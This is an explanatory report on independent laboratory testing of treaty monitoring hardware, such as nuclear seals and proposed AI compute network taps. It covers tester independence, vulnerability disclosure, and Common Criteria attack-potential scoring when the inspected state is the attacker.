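# Independent laboratory testing of whether an inspected operator could defeat monitoring hardware

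## What does monitoring hardware do, and why assume the inspected operator will attack it?

Monitoring hardware, such as seals, cameras, radiation sensors and power meters, records what happens at a site. An outside body, the inspectorate, relies on the readings to check whether the operator, who owns or runs the site, is keeping to agreed rules. When the inspectors leave, the device stays with the operator, the one party that might want it to give a wrong answer. In independent laboratory testing, people who did not build the device and have nothing to hide from it try to find out whether the operator could defeat it, meaning get past it without the inspectorate noticing.

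In a state that has promised not to divert nuclear material to weapons, an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency may check a container of spent reactor fuel, close the lid and fasten a seal across it. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* describes such devices as meant to detect unauthorized access, entry or tampering. Johnston and Garcia, who wrote the paper, belonged to the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which spent years attacking seals. The seal does not keep anyone out or sound an alarm when someone opens the lid, so an inspector has to come back and examine it for evidence of tampering. A seal that looks intact suggests that nobody has opened the container, but it does not prove it, because someone may have hidden the traces or fitted a counterfeit seal.

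Monitoring hardware for AI is newer and has mostly been proposed rather than built. Suppose two states agree to limit the training of new AI models (the computation that gives a model its abilities) but not inference (running finished models). An operator declares that a certain server does only inference. To check this, the inspectorate could attach a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a data link. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a design in which the operator stores the traffic and the tap gives the inspectorate only hashes, which are short codes computed from that traffic. The hashes commit the operator to a particular record without disclosing it. Later, the inspectorate picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching traffic into an isolated computer, which outputs only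 an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand. The tap is far more complicated than a seal on a lid, but in both cases the inspectorate is trusting a small device in somebody else's building.

Monitoring hardware is partly a substitute for visits that the host will not allow. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes something close to posting inspectors in data centres permanently, where they would work beside staff and handle the hardware. But an inspector who sees enough to be sure also sees things that the host wants to keep secret. An essay in War on the Rocks recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the category that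 needed intrusive inspection. When a host limits visits to protect its secrets, the operator has long stretches alone with the monitoring device.

### An attacker who owns the building

Most security equipment is designed to protect an owner's valuables from a thief with limited means, either an outsider or a dishonest employee. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that in treaty monitoring the adversary is the state that signed the treaty. That state owns the material and the facilities and can draw on national resources, while the inspectors are outside for much of the time. Johnston and colleagues called this a "backwards security problem" and complained that agencies were meeting it with much the same technology, people and strategies that they used against thieves.

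Because the operator has lawful custody of the device, most of the obstacles that would stop a thief are absent. The operator's staff have every reason to be in the room, so finding them next to the device is not evidence of tampering. In some inspections the inspector is not allowed to touch the container and has to watch while facility personnel fasten or remove the seal, yet in 2005 Johnston and colleagues knew of few if any seals whose designers had allowed for an installer with a hidden agenda. The operator also has more time than a thief, who has to finish before the guard comes round, and can work for an afternoon, stop, and think about the problem for a month.

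The operator also controls the power supply, temperature, lighting and network around the device, and can therefore choose the conditions in which it has to work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that an attacker will build replicas of the monitoring set-up, practise in secret, and use only attacks that have proved reliable on the real one. Its worst case is a government that has the best offensive cyber capabilities in the world and acts together with all its domestic companies. Whether a laboratory should assume this much in every test depends on how testers score the effort that an attack needs.

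Many operators will be honest, but the inspectorate has reason to assume an attack because how strongly a clean reading suggests honesty depends on how easily a cheating operator could get one. Suppose an honest operator always gets a clean reading, and a cheating operator gets one with probability *d*, either because the device misses the violation or because the operator has defeated it. By Bayes' rule, a clean reading then multiplies the odds that the operator is honest by 1/*d*. That factor is 100 if *d* is 0.01, but only about 1.1 if *d* is 0.9, in which case the inspectorate has learned almost nothing. Honest operators get clean readings whatever the value of *d*, so even years of their readings can't reveal it, and someone has to attack the device to find out.

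The operator does have one serious handicap, which is that the cheating has to stay hidden. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* borrows a model of the "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: monitoring deters cheating when the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught is greater than the expected gain. In the notation above, that is

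(1 − *d*) × *C* > *G*

where *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* the gain. If getting caught costs twenty times what the violation would bring in, any chance of detection above 5% is enough. An operator who has to cheat repeatedly is worse off still: at 5% a time, twenty independent attempts carry a 64% chance of at least one detection.

This is a real argument for cheap, layered and imperfect monitoring. But the 64% assumes that the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others, which isn't true for an operator who has practised on a replica until the method works every time. According to the draft, such an operator would have to get through every layer at once, on every attempt, but that helps only if the layers don't share a weakness.

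### Showing entry, resisting it, responding to it

A seal is meant to show that entry occurred. *Research on Improving Cargo Security* (Johnston, 2006) defines a lock as a device meant to delay, complicate or discourage entry. A tamper-responding enclosure detects an intrusion and either erases the cryptographic keys inside or disables the device.

Hardware can be good at one of these and useless at another. A heavy padlock shows no sign of having been opened by someone with the key, while a strip of fragile foil can be good evidence of tampering but won't stop anyone. Resistance alone gives little protection against an operator who has months to work, so an inspectorate mostly needs evidence, with response as a backup.

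Johnston and colleagues combined the two. An ordinary seal has to preserve the fact that someone opened it until an inspector arrives, and in the meantime the operator can erase or hide that fact, or substitute a fresh counterfeit. Their alternative stores a secret in the seal at installation, and opening the seal wipes the secret. The inspector looks for the secret instead of looking for damage. In one prototype, which the team built from less than $8 of parts, a display comes on at entry and alternates between the time of entry and a code for that minute. Only the inspectorate can know the right codes for future minutes, so when inspectors themselves open the container, a wrong or missing code means that someone got there before them. Copying the hardware gains the operator nothing without the secret. (That is the inventors' own assessment of their invention, which is exactly the sort of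 claim a second team ought to check.)

An enclosure that automatically wipes its keys after a knock or a dip in the power leaves the inspectorate without monitoring until someone replaces the unit. An operator could therefore knock the enclosure on purpose to avoid being monitored during that time.

### Reliability testing and vulnerability assessment

Reliability testing establishes whether monitoring equipment keeps working in heat, dust and vibration. Makers often have extensive results from such tests, but these do not show whether someone could defeat the equipment deliberately. That is the purpose of a vulnerability assessment, a structured attempt by testers to find, demonstrate and help fix ways of defeating it. If a sensor fails once in ten thousand hours in an environmental chamber, that rate is a fair guide to how often it will break down in the field, but not to how it will fare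 against someone who has found the one condition under which it always fails.

Johnston and colleagues ran into this confusion with radio-frequency tags and contact memory buttons, small electronic labels that facilities use to count and locate their stock. Both are very useful for counting, but the team found them easy to counterfeit and easy to move from one container to another without detection. Published descriptions of one nuclear inventory system that used the buttons nevertheless came to include the terms "surveillance" and "continuous monitoring", although nobody had made the buttons any harder to attack. The team recommended that assessors look for weaknesses as an adversary would instead of thinking like defenders, because in their experience security surveys and risk-management exercises too often served to justify whatever was already in place.

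AI monitors have had little such testing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed security features inside AI chips, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters. They concluded that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that operators could probably circumvent them until research makes substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more hopeful, finding that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. Baker and colleagues also think states could eventually verify such agreements, so the two reports disagree less than they seem to. Neither bases its conclusion on laboratory tests in which attackers failed to defeat a finished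 device.

### How monitoring fails

Monitoring can go wrong in four ways, and a laboratory attack on the device is much better at exposing some of them than others.

- An intrusion leaves no trace. Someone opens the container, and the inspector later finds a seal that looks untouched. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, judged most seals of the time highly vulnerable to simple and rapid attacks, though he thought that better seals, or better ways of using them, could change this.
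- The device reports something false. The Los Alamos team showed that commercial equipment could make civilian GPS receivers, which some operators use to track radioactive material in transit, give wrong times and positions. With a network tap, switching it off would not be enough, because the inspectorate would notice that the hashes had stopped. The operator would have to make the tap produce plausible false ones, which is harder.
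- The device works perfectly and watches the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues separate declared from undeclared computing for this reason: a flawless tap on a declared server records nothing about a hidden data centre. The War on the Rocks essay adds that a developer could spread one training run across several firms or countries, and that more efficient algorithms could let a run within the limit produce more capability than the limit's authors expected. Attacking the tap would reveal none of this, since there is nothing wrong with the tap.
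- A real warning goes down in the log as a fault. When a hash fails to match, the cause may be evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or software that misjudged an odd case. If the operator expects the inspectorate to accept the innocent explanation, deterrence weakens. If the inspectorate treats every glitch as a violation, the agreement soon collapses under false alarms.

Reliability testing matters for security because a device that often breaks down by itself gives a cheating operator a ready excuse. Inspectors who know the normal rate and pattern of faults are harder to mislead with that excuse. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for tests that identify the typical false alarms and their causes. It also calls for an investigation procedure, agreed in advance, that must conclude in favour of either technical error or malice.

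### The political setting in 2026

These questions became more urgent for AI in 2026, when people with influence over the technology began asking for limits that rivals could check. In August, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) responded to an open letter in which employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" frontier development. Its recommendations included faster work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay that also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Someone who holds both views would probably want a way to see what the other side is doing. Later that month the United States and China agreed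 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

As of early December 2026, no agreement reported from these efforts relies on compute monitors. In their talks, the US and China have focused on warning each other of serious AI incidents and sharing ways to test advanced systems, and the warning mechanism was not yet working in mid-November, as VOA reported in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two leaders met in Shenzhen that month and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the United States, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September.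 Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* lists the deadlines that followed, which concern outside auditors, internal controls and board committees.

Compute monitors have so far appeared in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the computation used in a training run and enforces the cap by tracking AI chips and verifying their use. Shih, Song and colleagues are more cautious about what is ready in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026). They write that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research and testing.

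## Who should do the testing, and what makes a laboratory independent?

Most parties that could test a monitoring device would prefer a particular result. The maker wants to sell it. The operator might want the testers to miss a flaw it has already found, or to write a report so damning that nobody installs the device. The inspectorate would have to rely on a bad device, but it may have worked on the device for years and want it approved. At least three kinds of tester already exist: teams inside national laboratories, commercial laboratories that a government licenses, and academics who test a product without asking its maker.

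### A team inside a national laboratory

Roger Johnston founded the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos and led it there from 1992 to 2007, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Roger Johnston, Ph.D., CPP*, and then at Argonne National Laboratory, also in the United States. In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2005) listed the team's members as including an artist, a former car-body repairman and an industrial psychologist, alongside physicists, technicians and students with security clearances.

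Sponsors who wanted a device or security programme examined funded the work. Argonne National Laboratory's *Vulnerability Assessment Team* lists more than 50 of them, including companies, US defence and intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The team chose its own attacks, following a 12-step process. It began by learning how people really used the device, then brainstormed attacks with no criticism allowed and developed the most promising ones far enough to judge whether they would work. The last four steps were to perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, and rigorously test both the attacks and the countermeasures. Johnston wrote that sponsors were rarely willing to pursue those four, partly because of the expense and partly because a demonstration makes security managers uncomfortable. Sponsors could therefore limit how much a report proved without changing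 its text.

The sponsor often owns the findings too, as Johnston noted in *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities*. In a 2006 talk, *How to Conduct an Adversarial Vulnerability Assessment*, he said findings should go to the highest appropriate level without editing by middle managers. The report should also identify the assessors and state any conflicts of interest, the constraints on their work, and the time and resources they used. Managers, not assessors, then decide what to fix. Assessors who don't have to pay for a repair have no reason to play down the need for one, but the sponsor can still ignore the report.

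The team had interests of its own. By 2012 it held ten US patents, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne Vulnerability Assessment Team*, and it had designed about 20 kinds of seal that it considered better than the ordinary ones it was attacking. Both its host laboratories work for the US Department of Energy. This tie is hardly a concern for a cargo seal, but it would be a serious one for a device meant to monitor American sites on behalf of another country.

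### Licensed commercial laboratories

Johnston held that a device does not "pass" a vulnerability assessment, and that testers who find no vulnerabilities should start again. Product certification, however, is designed to give passes. The two best-known schemes are Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, and FIPS 140 (now 140-3), the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Under both, the maker chooses and pays a commercial laboratory. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) called this a clear conflict of interest, because makers will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

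A US task force under Willis Ware recommended in 1970 that testers should act for the authority responsible for the system, and for a time the National Security Agency did the evaluations itself. This removed the conflict of interest, but an evaluation often took two or three years, and certified products fell well behind what was on the market.

The present schemes have two safeguards. A government body grants the certificate, using the laboratory's report, and the same government can withdraw the laboratory's licence. The certification body also has to make sure that the evaluators are competent, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But Murdoch and his co-authors knew of no case in which a laboratory had lost its licence, and they reported that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. The lack of revocations could mean that every laboratory behaved well,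 though the complaints suggest otherwise. (They were writing before version 140-3, so practice may have changed.)

They also found a payment terminal that was easy to tamper with, although its maker advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. They could not find out which laboratory had evaluated it or get a copy of the report. A licensed laboratory had done the work, but no government certification body had taken part. APACS, the trade body for UK banks, ran the approval scheme and called such devices "evaluated" instead of "certified". The banks depended on these terminals much as an inspectorate depends on a monitor, and their own trade body approved them. Outsiders did not know which laboratory had done the evaluation, so they could not put its licence at risk.

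Licensing does even less to control the scope of a test. The IBM 4758, a device that holds cryptographic keys for banks, reached the highest level of FIPS 140 after a stringent evaluation of its casing and core software, but the evaluation left out the software that enforced the rules the banks cared about. Researchers then found a flaw in that software that let them extract keys without breaking into the casing. The laboratory may have done everything asked of it. Murdoch and colleagues suggested that when other people rely on a certificate, makers should perhaps not be entirely free to choose the type of certification, its level and the laboratory. For example, makers could pay into a common fund and someone else could assign the laboratory, perhaps by lot.

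### Researchers who ask nobody's permission

Murdoch and his co-authors were academics at Cambridge and did not need the terminal maker's consent. In work of this kind, a university or research funder usually pays, the researchers choose the attacks, and anyone can read the paper. The maker can dispute the findings but can't edit them. Their research made the terminal's weakness public after a licensed laboratory had evaluated the device.

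Academics have a bias as well. They usually publish only successful attacks, so it is hard to tell from the literature how many devices resisted attack. Getting access to the devices is a bigger problem. Payment terminals are in shops everywhere, whereas an inspectorate might own a few dozen monitors and keep them under guard. The inspectorate would have to supply samples, and it could stop if it disliked the results.

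### A laboratory that the maker owned

A testing laboratory can be useful even if it is owned by the company whose products it examines. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Britain, where its own employees would help GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, examine its equipment and software (Fortune, 2019). The centre belonged to Huawei's UK subsidiary, but in March 2019 its oversight board published a report of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) described this as the most detailed public criticism of the company's products by any government up to then. The board did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

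Huawei owned the centre's building and employed its staff, but it did not control the Oversight Board's yearly report. Ernst & Young also audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year, and its sixth audit raised no major concerns, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020). Publicizing the problems did not get them fixed quickly. The same 2020 report found only limited progress on those from the year before.

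Huawei took the 2019 report as evidence that its equipment had no backdoors, a stronger claim than the board had made. In GSMA's much more favourable *Huawei NESAS Audit Summary Report* (2021), auditors for a mobile-industry scheme found that Huawei's development processes for 4G and 5G base stations met every requirement. The company may have improved in the meantime, but the auditors were assessing processes against a list, while the British centre was examining products. A buyer who saw only the audit would have had a much more positive impression.

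### A test of independence

The Huawei case suggests that a laboratory's independence depends less on who owns it or pays for the testing than on who controls what the testers may try and what happens to their report. A practical test is therefore whether any party with a stake in the result could, acting alone, have stopped the testers from finding a serious flaw or stopped the news from reaching those who rely on the device. A party might do so by picking a lenient laboratory, narrowing the scope, cutting the budget, withholding the report or overruling its conclusion. It might also retaliate against the testers, and Johnston's conditions for a good assessment rule out punishing assessors for what they find.

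| Arrangement | Could the maker do it? | Could the operator do it? | Could the inspectorate do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory team | Yes, if it is the sponsor | Yes, if the laboratory belongs to the operator's government | Yes, if it is the sponsor |
| Licensed commercial laboratory | Often, by choosing the laboratory and the scope | Only if its government runs the scheme or it controls the maker | Only if it runs the scheme |
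| Academics without consent | Only by keeping the device from them | Only by keeping the device from them | Yes, if it controls the supply of samples |

The inspectorate's interest in the result is the easiest to overlook, because an inspectorate seems to have every reason to want the truth. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner listed 25 signs that a security measure gives only the appearance of protection. Several fit an inspectorate and its backers at least as well as a manufacturer: there is great urgency to field something, people have already spent money and political capital on it, and they earnestly want it to work. Their rule was that those who develop or promote a technology should not decide whether to adopt it.

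*Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) describes the pressure on vulnerability assessments at the IAEA. The agency will deploy a seal only after a positive assessment, among other requirements. By then, agency staff and member states have put years into the design, and a negative result can waste that work. The paper's remedy, which the General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested in 1998, is to have assessors work with the designers from the earliest stage. The IAEA got an improved adhesive seal this way, although the method costs more and delays deployment.

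Early help makes the tester less independent of the designer, since an assessor who has spent two years improving a device will partly be judging their own work at the end. The obvious solution is to have one team advise the designers and another, with no part in the design, carry out the final assessment. This adds further cost, but without it the final result would depend on people who have already had a chance to notice any flaws.

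### Should the laboratory publish what it finds?

A software company can quickly fix a reported flaw over the internet, but Johnston pointed out that makers of physical devices cannot. Devices often reach users through a chain of dealers, so the maker may not know whom to warn, and new hardware can be slow and expensive to install. A published method of attack could remain usable until the new hardware is in place. When the Los Alamos team announced its results on seals in 1997, it named no commercial products and said it would not freely hand out methods, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997).

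But Johnston also found that vague warnings rarely lead to repairs. Organisations tend to see adopting a countermeasure as admitting past negligence, and sometimes act only under public pressure. Secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking the testers' work. Murdoch and his co-authors described banks that cited certification as evidence against customers who disputed a payment, but often withheld the reports, so the customers' experts could not look for gaps in them. An operator accused of cheating based on a monitor's reading would have the same complaint if the test reports were secret.

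Keeping a laboratory's report secret hinders some attackers more than others. A state will probably find many of the same flaws itself, so withholding the report mainly delays it, but a small firm with no attack team might never find them. Johnston advised assuming that adversaries understand the hardware and not depending on secrecy in the long run.

He also tried to quantify the decision with a Vulnerability Disclosure Index, which scores a flaw on 18 factors, such as the risk, the cost of countermeasures and how many organisations are affected, and divides the total by the maximum of 2,800 points. A score above 75% favours publishing enough detail for a qualified person to reproduce the attack, and a score from 68% to 75% favours publishing part of the detail. Scores between 12% and 68% favour restricted releases to security professionals or private warnings, and scores below 12% favour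 telling nobody. Sending false signals to civilian GPS receivers scored 69%, which matched the partial disclosure the team had already made.

A serious, easily exploited flaw in a monitor that one inspectorate uses against one known state could score zero on the index for risk (out of 300), number of organisations affected (200), ratio of defenders to attackers (200) and uncertainty about who the attacker is (100). Even with full marks on everything else, it would reach only 2,000 points, or 71%, so the index would never recommend full publication. If nobody has deployed the device yet, the score for organisations affected rises from zero to 200, and the maximum becomes 79%. The index is rough, and Johnston himself warned that "quantified ambiguity is still ambiguity". Still, the comparison suggests that a sensible policy for AI monitors, few of which exist, is to attack them and publish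 generously before anyone relies on them, and to be more careful afterwards.

The usual compromise in software is delayed disclosure, in which testers tell the maker first and publish once it has had time to respond. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that has coordinated such reports since 1988, explains the practice in its *CVD Guide*. A delay helps only if those who hear early have no reason to exploit the flaw. InternetNews' *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reported that a security firm broke with the centre partly because the centre's paying sponsors could see flaws before publication. With a treaty monitor, telling the maker early could amount to telling the operator early if both are in the same country. The delay also needs a fixed end, since a maker without a replacement ready will always want more time.

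A laboratory could instead split the report. The public part would give the type of weakness, the effort needed to exploit it and the result. A sealed annex would describe the method for the people who have to repair the device. Outsiders could then see that a device failed and roughly how badly, but for the rest they would have to trust whoever had read the annex.

Either compromise works better if the parties agree before testing starts who will receive which part of the findings and by what date, whatever the result. Otherwise someone embarrassed by a finding will cite security as a reason to withhold it. NTIA's *"Early Stage" Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Template* (2016), drawn up by a working group of the US telecommunications agency, gives companies a model for agreeing a process before flaws turn up. An inspectorate could go further and accept test results only if the parties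 have signed a publication rule.

### Who could test for two rival states?

If the United States and China monitored each other's data centres with the same device, each would be inspecting the other's operators while protecting its own. A flaw in the device could help either country evade monitoring, but could also keep it from detecting evasion by the other. Neither would therefore have much reason to believe the other's laboratory if it reported finding no flaws.

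There is little experience to go on. Johnston lectured on attacking seals to a joint US-Russian working group in Moscow in September 2006, according to the title page of *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, and an IAEA seal later incorporated the Moscow institute's idea about early assessment. Experts from rival states can evidently discuss the subject. *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) described technical exchange on verifying nuclear arms control as fragmented.

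A neutral laboratory in a third country, or under an international body, would be the easiest to explain to the public. Candidates for the more routine work include commercial firms in Germany and India listed in Common Criteria's *Licensed Laboratories*. But a licence to evaluate commercial products does not prove that a laboratory can match the best state attackers, and each government would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated or pressured the laboratory. Both might also have to show it details of AI chips that they would rather keep secret. The War on the Rocks essay on AI verification raises the question of what else any act of observation discloses, which applies to testing a monitor as much as to using one.

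With paired national laboratories, each state tests the device separately and relies on its own people. Neither has to find a neutral third party or reveal its best methods. However, a laboratory may find a flaw and keep it secret so that its own government can use it. This worry is plausible because the United States already has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether its agencies disclose the software flaws they discover. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposed giving such disclosure a legal basis.

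Suppose each laboratory has a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the other. If both report honestly, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. If one side keeps its discoveries to itself, there is a 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, chance that it alone knows of the flaw while the other side trusts the device. A third party could deter some of this concealment by planting a few flaws in the test units without telling either laboratory. A laboratory that repeatedly failed to report planted flaws would look incompetent or dishonest, and because it would not know which flaws were planted, it could not safely hide any it found.

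In a joint team, specialists from both states attack the device together, so neither side can conceal what they find. However, they will probably withhold their best attacks, because using one teaches it to the rival. Some of the best testers also work in places closed to foreign colleagues. The Argonne team, for example, had extensive classified laboratory space.

Of these, paired national laboratories look most necessary, because a government is unlikely to rely on the device for its security unless its own best people have tried to defeat it. A joint team is more useful earlier, when the design can still change and neither side reveals much by pointing out ordinary weaknesses. A neutral laboratory could then plant the test flaws, keep the sealed annexes, and check that the units that arrive on site match the ones both sides attacked, since these jobs require trust more than skill at attacking.

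## How strong an attacker should the laboratory assume?

A laboratory that both sides trust must still decide when to stop attacking. A team of three working for a week will miss flaws that thirty people could find in a year, and no laboratory can try everything a large state might. Product certification handles this by estimating how much effort a successful attack requires, then comparing that with the effort expected from the attacker the device is meant to resist. Common Criteria, the product-security standard from the previous section, calls the effort an attack requires the attack potential.

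### Five factors and a total

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from finding the flaw to carrying out the attack | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise, meaning general skill in attacking this type of product | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several different fields 8 |
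| Knowledge of this particular device | Public 0; restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) 3; sensitive (known to certain teams at the maker) 7; critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
| Window of opportunity, meaning the access the attack needs | Unlimited 0; easy (less than a day, fewer than 10 samples) 1; moderate (less than a month, fewer than 100 samples) 4; difficult (a month or more, or at least 100 samples) 10; none, in which case the attack is impossible |
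| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

A higher total means a harder attack, and therefore a better device. The total falls into one of five bands:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Strongest attacker the device resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None on the scale |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
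| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

Testers score each attack that works. If the maker claims that a device resists High attackers and one successful attack scores 21, the device fails.

According to the methodology, these values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology. The scoring can also be loose. In one example, a layman with ordinary equipment and "easy" access guesses a passcode in about 42 hours on average. The table assigns one point for the time and one for the access, but the example's total is one. (Nobody controls access to the terminals in the example, which might justify zero points for access, but then the access should be classed as unlimited, not "easy".) One point makes no difference at such a low total, but it would move a total of 19 into the next band.

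The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also publish this method as a standard. In May 2026, a technically revised edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2022 text, so a laboratory scoring a device now should use the values in the new edition.

### One attack, scored twice

Suppose testers find a way to defeat a monitoring device. The attack takes a month (4 points), and it needs an expert (6), design documents that the maker shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3) and specialised equipment (4). The attacker has to work on the device itself for ten days of that month.

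If the attacker is an outsider, such as a maintenance contractor who gets into the room for short spells, needing ten days of access adds 4 points. The total is 21, so the attack needs High potential. The operator needs the same ten days to carry out the same attack on the same hardware, but it has the device in its own building, where nobody will ask what its staff are doing. Its access therefore counts as unlimited and adds no points, which lowers the total to 17, or Moderate potential.

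Custody makes more difference to some attacks than to others. With the other four factors held at 17 points, the totals are:

| Access the attack needs | Outsider | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 18, Moderate | 17, Moderate |
| Ten days | 21, High | 17, Moderate |
| The whole month | 27, Beyond High | 17, Moderate |

In the last row, a laboratory that assumed an outside attacker could give the device the highest rating, but the same device would fail the top two levels if the attacker were the operator. A laboratory that assumed an outsider might not even list the attack as a weakness. The methodology sets the window to "none" and treats the attack as impossible if regular patrols would catch the contractor before the month was up, even though in a treaty setting the operator employs the patrols.

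Custody may also reduce the points for knowledge. An operator will want to study the design before it lets a foreign device into its building, and once it has the documents, a non-disclosure agreement won't stop it from using them to plan an attack. Subtracting those 3 points leaves 14, the lowest score in the Moderate range.

The inspectorate can recover some of the points by keeping spare units under guard. Common Criteria counts access as unlimited only if the attacker runs no risk of detection during access and can easily get enough samples. Some attacks destroy most of the devices they are tried on, and an operator with a single installed unit could not risk that. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) scores samples and window of opportunity separately. This suits monitoring hardware better, because testers can assume the operator has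 unlimited time and still credit the inspectorate for guarding the spares. The credit should be modest if the operator is a state that could build replicas, though building them takes knowledge and equipment, which also add points.

The operator may also have too little time to complete an attack. In the methodology's example, an attack that takes two weeks is impossible because the key changes every week. Unannounced inspections could have a similar effect on an attack that leaves the device visibly open for days.

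### Where the scale stops

The top band starts at 25 points, which is lower than its name suggests. An attack scores 19 points if it takes more than six months and 6 if it requires an expert. A device therefore gets the highest rating even if one expert could defeat it in seven months with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access. The five factors can add up to 57 points, or 47 without the window of opportunity, but every score from 25 upwards gets the same label, so the rating does not distinguish this device from one that would take a national laboratory ten years to defeat.

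When the operator is a state, a "Beyond High" rating is therefore weak reassurance. A laboratory would tell the inspectorate much more by reporting the points for each factor, along with the hours, people and money the attack required. It should also mark which figures are estimates, because evaluators often estimate what an attack would take without completing it.

Common Criteria acknowledges that weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination, since one can open the way to another. The basic model also leaves out attacks that depend on luck. It has a further gap for monitoring hardware, because no factor covers the traces that an attack leaves for an inspector to find later. A seal that someone can open in two minutes still works if opening it always leaves a visible scratch. The laboratory therefore has to define a successful attack as one that the inspectorate's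 own staff fail to notice, and score only those attacks.

Smartcards have their own version of the method. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares it with the general method for an industry group that certifies secure chips and software. The smartcard version assigns different points and requires a total of 31 for a card to count as resisting High attackers, so a total can be interpreted only if the report names the method used. It also scores identifying an attack and exploiting it separately, while the general method combines them.

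Separating the cost of finding a flaw from the cost of using it matters when an operator has many identical monitors. If finding a flaw costs $10 million and using it costs $5,000 per device, defeating 2,000 devices costs $20 million, or $10,000 each. If the attacker had to spend $10 million on every device, the total would be $20 billion. O'Donoghue raises a related complaint about the smartcard version, which evaluators apply to products it was never meant for because there are few established alternatives. Smartcards often share secret keys, so losing one key can compromise a whole class of cards. When each device has a unique key, losing one compromises only that device, unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack on others. For monitors, a laboratory should probably report the cost of defeating the thousandth device as well as the first.

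### Grading the protection, or grading the attacker

FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, grades the protection in a device and does not score attacks on it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its four levels as increasing and qualitative. An overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) and AMD's *Physical Security*, a guide from the chip maker, give the main physical requirements:

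- Level 1 asks for production-grade components.
- Level 2 adds an opaque covering or enclosure and evidence of tampering.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure or coating, and detection of tampering at covers and doors, with immediate erasure of unprotected secrets. The module must also have built-in protection against abnormal operating conditions or pass rigorous tests under them.
- Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure. Protection against abnormal conditions has to be built in, as does protection against faults that an attacker induces on purpose.

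Level 4 is a good starting point for a monitor, since the operator controls the temperature and the power supply. But laboratories work from set test requirements and the vendor's evidence, as a NIST publication on the standard explains, so a level records which protections a module has, not how long they would hold up. The levels also concern only the module and the secrets inside it. An operator might leave the casing alone and feed false data to a sensor outside it, and the module would then sign a false reading. An operator under inspection, unlike an ordinary owner, may also be glad when the module erases its keys and stops.

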